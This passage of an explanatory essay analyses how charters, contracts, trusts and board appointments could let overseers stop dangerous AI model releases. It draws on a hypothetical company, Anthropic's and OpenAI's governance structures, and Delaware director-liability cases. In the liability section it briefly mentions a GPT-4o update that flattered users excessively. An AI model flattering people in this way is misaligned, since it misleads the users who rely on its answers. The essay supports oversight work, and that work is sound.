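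Before considering laches, the court had to decide whether the provisions were void or voidable. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that a company can raise defences such as laches for a voidable act but not for a void one. An act is voidable if the company had any lawful way to achieve the same thing, even if it chose the wrong one, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*. The founder's rights were at most voidable. The fund's claims had arisen in 2014, and the court took a three-year limit from an ordinary statute of limitations, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*.

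For anyone drafting a release right today, section 122(18) matters more than the Supreme Court's decision, because it gives the permission that the Court of Chancery found missing. It covers contracts with stockholders, which is another reason to give the Safety Trust a share, since a nonprofit that owns no stock falls outside its wording. The section also lets the contract require a third party's consent, so the trust could sign the agreement and have an outside evaluator give the approval. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign and perform such a contract.

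The 2026 decision does make an existing agreement safer as it ages. Cooley expects it to make challenges to the basic validity of such agreements harder in practice (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026). A stockholder who waits more than three years to challenge Larkmoor's contract risks having the claim time-barred.

A charter provision is still the better choice if the stockholders will vote for it, since section 141(a) allows the charter to make exceptions. Morgan Lewis reports that after the 2024 ruling, NVCA similarly recommended using the charter for covenants that give stockholders control. According to NVCA's notes, an investor whose consent right is in the charter can argue that an act taken without that consent is void or voidable, whereas a breach of contract may lead only to damages.

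### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

Investors' consent rights show that companies can work under binding vetoes. Founders routinely accept them, often before the company has a product. But an investor who gives up a veto risks its own money, while a safety right mostly protects people outside the deal.

Suppose an investor owns 5 per cent of Larkmoor and can insist on a seven-day delay, which would cost the company $70 million. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a fault that would cause $5 billion of harm, which would come to light during the extra week. Larkmoor would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm.

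| Who is counting | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The investor | $1.25 million | $3.5 million |
| Larkmoor | $25 million | $70 million |
| Everyone affected | $250 million | $70 million |

Both the investor and a chief executive who thought only of the company's money would waive the delay. Neither would be acting irrationally or breaking a promise to anyone with a right to complain. An investor's veto is therefore a good model for how to word a safety right, but not for who should hold it.

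#### Waiver

Under NVCA's October 2025 investors' rights agreement, the company and the Requisite Holders can generally waive a term, even retroactively, and the waiver binds investors who didn't agree to it or didn't know about it. That suits people who share a financial interest and want to close a deal quickly. In a clause governing AI releases, it would let management release a system without the required consent and get the breach waived afterward.

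The same agreement has a stricter rule that drafters can copy for a safety right. If a provision names an investor, nobody can waive it against that investor without the investor's written consent. Larkmoor's clause applies this rule to amendments, which require the trust's consent, and forbids waivers altogether.

Investors' contractual rights usually also end when the company lists its stock, is sold or goes into liquidation. Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement* calls these rights transitional, since investors can then sell their stock if they dislike how the company is run. People who might be injured by a dangerous model cannot escape the risk by selling stock, and a listing may give the company the money to build larger models. A safety right should therefore continue after a listing and bind any buyer.

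#### Hold-up

Anyone who can stop a harmless launch can try to charge for permission, which economists call hold-up. If the Safety Trust had to approve releases and could stall one for ten days, Larkmoor would rather pay the trust $90 million than lose $100 million to the delay. Between a company and its investors, such a payment moves money from one group of owners to another. In a safety deal it would be worse, because the trust would be selling a protection that belongs to people outside the deal.

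The sample clause limits this danger by leaving approval to directors, who would breach their duties if they sold their votes. The trust can only enforce the clause and refuse changes to it. The ban on payments should not stop the trust from requiring safety measures, such as another test or a stronger filter, before it agrees to a change.

Payment can also be indirect. If the chief executive sets the trust's budget every year, the trust may become more willing to consent to launches around budget time, even if no one mentions a launch. Larkmoor should fund the trust for several years in advance.

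#### Who would sue

Investors have lawyers and a financial reason to watch the company. Most people whom a model might harm don't know that Larkmoor has a release clause, and they generally have no contractual right to enforce it. NVCA's agreement expressly denies rights to outsiders unless it provides otherwise. It makes one exception: the investors' directors and the funds behind them may enforce its indemnification terms, which cover their legal costs and liabilities, as though they had signed it. A release contract can likewise let a named outsider enforce its terms.

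Larkmoor shouldn't extend the power to every user, because a competitor could open an account and ask a court to stop each launch. One well-funded trust is easier to manage, perhaps with a state attorney general who can enforce the right if the trust fails to act.

Ordinary stockholders are an unreliable backup. They bear their share of the cost of a delay, and a suit to stop a launch may win them nothing. Lawyers sometimes take cases about corporate rules hoping that the company will have to pay their fees, but they can't count on it. In the Moelis case, the reversal canceled $6 million in legal fees that the company would otherwise have owed. The trust needs its own money for lawyers, and providing $5 million would cost Larkmoor as much as half a day's delay.

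The trust also needs timely information. If it receives the evidence package on the 10th, along with the committee, it has ten days to ask a court to stop an unapproved launch on the 20th. If it first hears of the launch that day, it may not win a court order until the 24th. If the engineers then need another day to comply, 3 million daily users will have had the model for five days, which is 15 million user-days of exposure.

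## Controlling releases by choosing the directors

Larkmoor's Safety Trust can go to court over an unapproved launch, but its Class S share carries no vote on directors. Suppose instead that Larkmoor had given the trust no rights over releases but let it elect and remove four of the seven directors. To stop a launch on the 20th, the trust would have to persuade its four directors to forbid it, or replace them with people who might.

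Stockholders in ordinary companies have the same indirect power. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given it to a body that is supposed to put the public's interest ahead of profit.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, which pushes directors to favour stockholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation's directors may also weigh the public's interests. The public can't vote them out if they don't, but the trust, as a stockholder, can vote them out.

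Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which is set up to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit named beneficiaries. Its aim matches the public purpose in Anthropic's charter. It has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees choose their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment.

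The first trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only Shah is still a trustee. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed three others in October: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

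The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. In 2023 this stock let the trust elect one of Anthropic's five directors, with the number rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years.

The trust reached that majority on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment, but may have held it for only 38 days. Kingston, a business ethics professor writing on an online forum, notes that Jay Kreps left the board on 22 May. After that departure, Kingston counts three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. In early October, loops still listed one of the trust's four seats as vacant.

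### Board seats and votes after the listing

Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of common stock, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
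| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the trust elects four directors and the holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three. Those three are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president and board chair), and a director Anthropic had yet to name. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports that the trust has four of the seven seats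 after the listing.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their joint Class F share, according to Financial Express. A majority decides, The Straits Times reports, so any four founders can direct it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

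The trust's majority of board seats and the founders' 50.1 per cent apply to different votes, so they cannot be added together. The trust's directors can outvote the other directors, and the founders can outvote all other stockholders on general matters. Changing the charter ordinarily takes both a board proposal and a stockholder vote, so each group could probably block a change that the other wanted.

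#### How firm the majority is

If the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the other three all want a launch, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it to stop it. If each has an 80 per cent chance of sharing the trustees' view of a particular model, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent.

The trust's four directors are just enough for an ordinary quorum, so they can meet without the board's other three directors. But if one of the four is ill and the other three directors stay away, the board can't vote. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, its three remaining directors can at best tie with the other three, which wouldn't stop a launch.

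The registration statement says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, but there appear to be exceptions. The newsletter thezvi, in its analysis of the filing, calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the rest. If the trust can't freely fill or empty that seat, it can count on only three of seven directors. The newsletter also reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

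The trust's power depends heavily on what that override covers. If it covers individual elections of directors, the people who build and sell the models could undo the trust's choices. If it covers only changes to the trust's own terms, it is a slower threat, more like the 2023 "failsafe", which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained seats. The section to check for the current rules on removal, the unusual seat and the override is the filing's "Description of Capital Stock". The final prospectus takes precedence over the 26 October version.

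The trust's power to remove directors could also weaken later. Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to KSL. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's statute, stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, meaning something like serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. A disagreement over a launch would not be cause, so the trust would need a charter provision preserving its right to remove directors without cause.

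### What the trust can see and review

A trust can't press its directors about a launch it doesn't know is coming. In the 2023 arrangement, the charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. An ordinary launch probably doesn't trigger this notice, because management decides on it without any board action.

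Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or where the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. This right is useful to a trustee who has heard about a model and wants its test results, but it only requires the company to share information when asked.

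Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added to these rights in 2026. The trust may request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. It also receives regular briefings. Along with the reports from management, these powers let trustees check the company's account of its own safety. But a reviewer's comments may arrive 37 days after the directors receive the report, and the policy doesn't require the company to delay a launch until they arrive, so they may come too late to stop it.

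The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but it can't refuse an ordinary launch. Apart from that approval power, it acts through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit notes that they also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves.

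### From a trustee's objection to a stopped launch

If a trustee thinks Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, stopping the launch could take seven steps:

1. The trustee learns of the launch and gets enough evidence to object.
2. The other trustees agree to act.
3. The trust raises the objection with the directors it elected.
4. The board meets and votes on whether to take the decision back from management.
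5. If the trust's directors refuse to stop the launch, the trust removes them and elects others.
6. The new board meets and votes.
7. The chief executive carries out the board's order. If he won't, the board replaces him.

Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't say how many days the trustees need to act. Larkmoor's figures give a rough idea. Suppose its trust elects four of the seven directors, and trustee and board meetings each require three days' notice. The launch is on the 20th, and the engineers need a day to withdraw a released model.

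| Situation | Trustees meet | Board votes to stop | Users' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees get the evidence on the 10th and their directors agree | 13th | 16th | None |
| The directors refuse on the 16th, but the trust has replacements ready | 13th and 19th | 22nd | 9 million user-days |
| The directors refuse, and finding replacements takes 30 days | 13th and 19th | 22nd of the next month | 99 million user-days |
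| Trustees first hear of the launch on the 20th and their directors agree | 23rd | 26th | 21 million user-days |

By comparison, a safety committee with its own veto could vote on the 13th. Larkmoor's ten days give the trust enough time if its directors agree with it, but not enough to replace them.

A drafter could speed up the second case by letting the trust remove and elect directors with a signed written consent. The trust could then act on the 16th, the day its directors refused, and the new board could meet on the 19th, one day before launch. The trust would need a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve and passed the usual checks. The new directors would have three days to read the package, and they couldn't properly promise the trust their votes in advance, because directors have to use their own judgement. In that position, they would probably postpone the launch rather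 than ban it.

The thirty-day search may be optimistic. The seat listed as vacant on 7 October had apparently been empty for 138 days, since Kreps left. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* complained that the trust had earlier left a board seat unfilled and hadn't replaced Matheny, who left in December 2023, or Christiano, who left in April 2024. No emergency forced the trustees to hurry in any of these cases, so the gaps show how long routine appointments take and are only weak evidence of how fast the trust could act under pressure.

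### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger appointment power. Under the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, it appoints every director of the operating company and can remove them, so it doesn't need four appointees to agree in order to outvote three directors elected by someone else.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it elects | Four of seven | All |
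| Financial stake in the company | None | About 26% when OpenAI restructured |
| Overlap with the company's board | Trustees and directors are separate people | Most directors may sit on both boards |
| Direct power over a release | None over an ordinary launch | Its safety committee can halt one |

The Foundation's money comes largely from its stake in OpenAI, so it loses money if a delayed launch makes the company less valuable. Anthropic's trust faces no such loss. OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission is meant to offset the Foundation's financial interest.

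The overlap between the boards is more of a problem. If the operating company's board approved a dangerous launch, most of the people entitled to dismiss its directors could be the same people who approved it, so the power to appoint directors would do little to correct the decision.

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can stop a launch without replacing any directors, because its Safety and Security Committee can order a halt. If the operating company's directors let management ignore the committee, the Foundation can enforce the order by removing them. Anthropic's trust has to use its appointment power, which is slower, both to stop a launch and to enforce that decision.

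### November 2023

Under both arrangements, the board's last resort is to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried this in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation directly.

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Their public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

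Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On Sunday night the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

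On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review.

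Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote on the nonprofit's board. The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company together without him. If nine in ten employees leave for a company with plenty of computing power, the board has little left to supervise, and those employees can continue the same work without such a board overseeing them.

The episode is weaker evidence about releases because, according to WilmerHale's findings, nobody was trying to stop a launch. The directors had also prepared poorly. They had no lasting successor ready, had not won over the staff or the main investor, and never gave employees a detailed reason. A board that dismissed an executive for launching a model against its written order would have a simpler case to explain, though it is hard to say whether that would have kept 700 people from signing.

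Anthropic's trust would face similar pressure, possibly more. Its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would normally keep his board seat because the founders' share dominates the vote for that seat. The founders have worked together for years and hold senior posts in the company. Most existing stockholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, so employees would have to hold their shares while the price fell. Employees also hold Class E stock, which ends when the founders' share does, and thezvi's account of the override suggests that they and the founders could respond with votes as well as resignations.

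A board that can only keep or dismiss its chief executive may put up with a launch it dislikes, because few directors would risk losing most of the staff to delay it by seven days, and the chief executive would know that.

### A slow power over many launches

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to deal with long-range questions, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate future models carefully instead of rushing to release them first. It did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and it never presented the trust as a way to stop individual launches.

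On this view, the trust influences releases mainly by choosing directors. A director who understands the dangers and owes the seat to the trust will ask harder questions for years, without any trustee having to object. Executives who expect those questions may drop a weak proposal before it reaches the board.

Larkmoor can be used to estimate how much this could be worth. The company makes six major releases a year, or 18 in three years. If one in twenty should be stopped, it would plan an average of 0.9 bad releases in that time. Suppose an ordinary board would catch 60 per cent of them and a board chosen for its judgement would catch 80 per cent. The better board would stop an extra 0.18 bad releases, which would prevent $900 million of harm if each one did $5 billion of harm. Even if it also delayed three harmless models by a week each, at a total cost of $210 million, the public would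 still gain $690 million.

But the calculation assumes that major releases come to the board for a vote, as they do at Larkmoor. Anthropic's policy gives its directors no vote on ordinary deployments. Good directors there can improve the rules and the choice of chief executive, but they may never get to judge whether a particular model should be released.

It also assumes that the trustees can recognise good judgement about AI. After the early trustees left, Kingston observed that foreign policy and economic disruption seemed well represented on the trust, but the problem of losing control of AI less so. In the autumn, Thezvi called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Stubbs, who joined in October, advises the government on national security. The trustees can ask for expert advice and may still choose well, but their backgrounds make them more likely to pick capable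 generalist directors who rely on management to explain the models.

The opposing view is that choosing directors gives the trust little control over an imminent release. Once in office, a director can change, come to trust the executives, or honestly disagree with the trustees about a model. The trust can respond only by removing the director, which takes longer than the time left before a launch.

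Larkmoor could keep its charter rule that major releases need two yes votes from the three-member safety committee, and let the trust elect two of the three members. Those two could then stop a launch at a single meeting by withholding their votes, because the third member couldn't approve it alone. The trust should receive the evidence package at the same time as its two members, keep two vetted replacements on call, and fill any vacancy within 14 days. An empty seat would count as a missing yes vote, so a slow appointment would hold up the launch instead of helping it through.

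## Directors' oversight duties and liability

Larkmoor's Safety Trust may choose two of the three committee members, but once elected they owe duties to the company, as every director does. If they neglect those duties and the company loses money, a stockholder can sue them on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, so neither the stockholder who sued nor anyone the model injured receives money directly.

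Delaware courts have developed the rules on directors' oversight duties in a line of cases that began in 1996. None of the leading cases concerned an AI model, so applying them to a release means arguing by analogy from cases about ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft.

### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer Medicare and Medicaid patients, but it gave consulting contracts and research grants to doctors, some of whom referred patients to it. The company eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the company.

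*In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) distinguishes two ways directors can cost a company money: making a decision that turns out badly, and failing to consider something that deserved their attention.

Courts usually judge a bad decision under the business judgment rule, which concerns how the directors decided rather than whether they were right. A judge who thinks a decision was stupid still can't hold the directors liable for it if they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company.

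Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information, including on its compliance with the law. He left the system's level of detail to their judgement. He also set a high bar for holding directors liable for inattention, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Caremark's directors were far from such a failure, because they had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and expert advice that the contracts were lawful. Allen approved a settlement that consisted mostly of promises to supervise better.

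The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file reports of suspicious transactions. The court set out two ways for directors to breach the duty, which Compliance Week calls conditions for liability:

1. The directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
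2. They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so missed problems that needed their attention.

Directors are liable for failing in their oversight duties only if they knew they weren't doing their job. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. If there were no warning signs, courts judge directors' good faith by what the directors did to set up a reporting system, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) explains.

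Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. *Stone* treated conscious neglect of oversight as disloyalty, so the clause doesn't protect directors against a proven oversight claim.

### Hearing nothing, and hearing without acting

Oversight suits rarely got far until June 2019, when Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* reversed the dismissal of one against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at the privately held ice cream maker had killed three people. The company recalled every product, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

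In the year before the outbreak, managers received ten reports of listeria that allegedly never reached the board. VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that the stockholder found no mention of them in that year's board minutes. Managers briefed the directors on operations but could choose whether to include food safety. The legal site JD Supra quotes the court as saying that the oversight duty "would be a chimera" if such discretionary reporting were enough for an "essential and mission critical" matter.

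A board that hears about AI models only when the chief executive chooses to mention them is in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. Larkmoor sells only access to its models, so their safety is probably as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. The argument is weaker for a company such as Microsoft, which sells many other things.

Clovis Oncology's directors, by contrast, received plenty of information. The company had no products on the market and one promising lung cancer drug, according to *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). The drug's trial protocol allegedly counted a patient's response only if a later scan confirmed it. To keep up with a rival drug, managers published figures that included unconfirmed responses.

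The court in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* rejected the claim that the board had no reporting system, since a committee was responsible for compliance and the directors reviewed detailed trial data at every meeting. But it let the suit continue because the stockholders had alleged in enough detail that the directors, who were experts, knew the published figures broke the protocol and did nothing. The defendants disputed that the protocol required confirmation.

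In September 2021 the Court of Chancery also let a suit proceed against Boeing's directors over two fatal 737 MAX crashes. JD Supra reports that the board later agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the ruling that directors should document their work on safety in records they can produce when stockholders ask for them.

These rulings came before trial, when a court must assume that a complaint's well-pleaded facts are true. They show what a stockholder must allege for a suit to proceed, but they don't establish that any of these directors acted in bad faith.

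### Officers

Management makes most release decisions, so the chief executive's liability matters too. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that a company's officers also owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned McDonald's former head of human resources, who allegedly ignored complaints of sexual harassment and harassed employees himself.

An officer's oversight duty generally covers only their own area. Within it, they must try in good faith to set up a reporting system, respond to warning signs and report those signs to their superiors. But an officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it concerns another department. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they act in bad faith. Five weeks after its ruling on officers' duties in the McDonald's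 lawsuit, the court dismissed the claims against the board, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

If Larkmoor's head of testing is an officer, withholding a serious test result from the committee could therefore breach the officer's duties as well as Larkmoor's rules. Larkmoor should formally appoint the head of testing as an officer, so that nobody can later argue that they were an ordinary employee.

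### Bad bets

Directors don't breach their oversight duty merely because a risk the company took leads to losses. Citigroup lost heavily on securities backed by subprime mortgages, and its stockholders sued the directors for missing warning signs such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of subprime lenders.

In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed these oversight claims. The warning signs showed that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. Citigroup also had a risk committee that met eleven times in 2006 and twelve in 2007. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* summarises the holding as a refusal to make directors personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks unless they acted in bad faith. One claim survived, over the former chief executive's $68 million severance package.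 Troutman (2009) describes it as a corporate waste claim, which is separate from oversight.

A dangerous model could fall on either side of this line. If Larkmoor spends $500 million on a model that nobody buys, that is a business risk. If it loses $500 million because it released a model in breach of a safety law, the case looks more like *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, where the court expected boards to be especially rigorous in their oversight when outside regulation governs a company's most important operations.

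California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a release that breaks the framework may also break the law. Knowingly breaking the law for profit is bad faith. If Larkmoor's directors knowingly approved an unlawful release because a $1 million fine was cheaper than a day's delay, they could be personally liable for whatever the breach cost the company.

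Directors' liability is harder to determine when neither the company's framework nor the law covers a danger. For example, the excessive flattery in the GPT-4o update was not among the risks that OpenAI's framework tracks. A stockholder could compare it to the product safety failures at Blue Bell and Boeing, but the directors could answer that it was an ordinary product fault, and they might well win.

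Damages in these suits also cover only the company's losses, so fear of being sued will not make a board as careful as the public would want, even if every suit succeeds.

### How each release right affects exposure

Every board has a duty of oversight, whether or not it holds a release right. Such a right changes what directors are likely to know and what a stockholder can later prove they did about it.

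| Right | What the records are likely to contain | Where directors are most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative approval | A vote, with the package behind it | They voted yes knowing that the release broke the law |
| Veto or delay right | A vote if the committee acted, possibly nothing if it didn't | They had a warning and let the deadline pass |
| Reversal right | Dated warnings from people using the model | They left the model available after learning that its safeguards had failed |
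| Notification right | Proof that the package arrived | They received a warning and never answered it |
| No right | Minutes that may never mention a model | They had no way of learning about the company's main danger |

An approval right protects directors best from liability, provided they use it properly. A vote after reading the package and questioning the testers is a decision, so the business judgment rule should cover it even if the model later causes a disaster. Larkmoor's two-vote rule, reading period and written list of evidence therefore protect the directors as well as the public.

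A veto leaves more room for argument. A committee that reads a release package and decides not to object has made a decision, but outsiders can't distinguish this from never opening the package. Recording in the minutes that "the committee considered the release and decided not to object" would solve the problem. A few such entries could cover Larkmoor's fourteen minor releases a year.

The full board can normally take a launch decision back from the chief executive, whether or not it has a release right. Directors who have only a notification right would therefore have a poor defence if they said they had no power to act on what they learned. Removing a release right from the company's rules doesn't make directors any safer from liability, because the board can still intervene, and the directors lose a procedure that would have shown them doing their job.

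### Whether ignorance is safer

One objection to giving boards more information is that it could increase directors' legal risk. Directors can't consciously disregard a warning they never see, so those worried about lawsuits might prefer less detailed reports.

The crudest version of this strategy, having no reporting system at all, would be the first kind of breach. Blue Bell's directors allegedly heard nothing about listeria, and their ignorance helped the stockholder's case. But a board could avoid that breach with a modest system. Allen left the level of detail to business judgement, so directors might ask for a short quarterly summary that seldom contains anything alarming, and it would be hard to prove that they chose it in bad faith.

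Invented figures illustrate how strong the temptation could be. If detailed packages brought Larkmoor's committee twelve serious warnings a year and it failed to answer one in twenty, the chance of leaving at least one unanswered would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. With thin reports containing only two warnings a year, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

The directors can do better by answering warnings more reliably. If the company secretary logs each warning, assigns it to someone and brings it back to the next meeting, the committee might miss only one in 200. It would then have about a 6 per cent chance of leaving any of the twelve unanswered, which is lower than with the thin reports. It would also learn about all twelve dangers.

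To win on this ground, a stockholder must show that the directors consciously failed to respond, and that the failure was sustained or striking enough to amount to bad faith. If the committee orders a test, hears the result and reasonably concludes that the model is safe, it has responded, even if that conclusion is wrong.

The worry is therefore justified mainly for boards that expect to be disorganised. Allen defended the high bar for liability on the grounds that it encourages qualified people to serve as directors while still giving them a reason to perform. The cases can't show how often directors deliberately avoid information, because a board that succeeds leaves little evidence for a stockholder to find.

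### A launch with an ignored warning

Suppose Larkmoor promises in its safety framework not to release a model whose filter lets through more than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. On 10 March every director receives the package for a launch on 20 March. The summary lists a failure rate of 3 per cent, but page 40 contains an objection, signed by a tester, that lists a rate of 9 per cent on a newer set of requests.

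The committee meets on the 19th and approves the launch unanimously. The minutes read: "After discussion, the committee approved the release." In May someone uses the weakness the tester found, and Larkmoor pays $500 million.

#### Getting the records

A stockholder who suspects a breach can use section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute to inspect company records. The stockholders in the Clovis case obtained about 3,000 pages this way before they sued.

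Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A stockholder must now describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The records normally available include the charter, the bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. Emails are generally not included. A court can order more if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that specific further records are essential. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

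Larkmoor's committee took an action when it voted, so the stockholder should get both the minutes and the package, including page 40.

#### Getting past the board

The right to sue belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to use it. To sue without asking the board first, a stockholder must show that a majority of the directors (four of the seven at Larkmoor) couldn't consider the claim impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability.

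Only three directors voted for the launch, but all seven received the package, so the stockholder can argue that the other four also saw the objection and did nothing. Those four are in a better position than the committee, because they could reasonably expect the committee to deal with the objection. If the package had gone only to the three who voted for the launch, the suit would probably fail at this point, unless one of the other four depended on a committee member or was otherwise too close to one.

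#### Pleading bad faith

The stockholder would allege that the framework set a limit of 5 per cent, that California law required Larkmoor to follow its framework, and that the directors had a signed report showing 9 per cent. The minutes do not show that anyone asked about it. The stockholder would ask the court to infer from this that the committee knew and went ahead anyway.

The directors would reply that nobody noticed page 40, which would be negligence, not bad faith. They would add that they relied in good faith on management's summary, as section 141 allows. The outcome is uncertain, but the bare minutes would weaken their defense. A different response to the same warning could lead to a very different suit.

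| What happened in March | Records available to the stockholder | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approved, and the minutes ignore the objection | The minutes and the package | The suit has a fair chance of going forward |
| A member asked for a retest on the 10th, the result on the 17th was 2 per cent, and the committee approved | The minutes, the package and the retest | Dismissal, even if the retest turns out to be wrong |
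| The directors had only a notification right and never met | No minutes of the launch, and perhaps not the package | Hard to plead, although the directors did less |
| Management removed the objection from the package | The minutes and an incomplete package | The directors are probably safe, but the officer who removed it may not be |

The third row shows a gap in the amended section 220. If the board took no action on the release, the company can argue that the package wasn't sent "in connection with" a board action. Stockholders may therefore never see warnings that the board received under a notification right. Larkmoor can close the gap by having the board vote to note each package and record any objection in its minutes.

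In the second row, Larkmoor would not have had to delay the launch, because the result arrived three days before it. If the suit in the first row settled for as much as Boeing's did, the settlement would equal the cost of almost 24 days of delay.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

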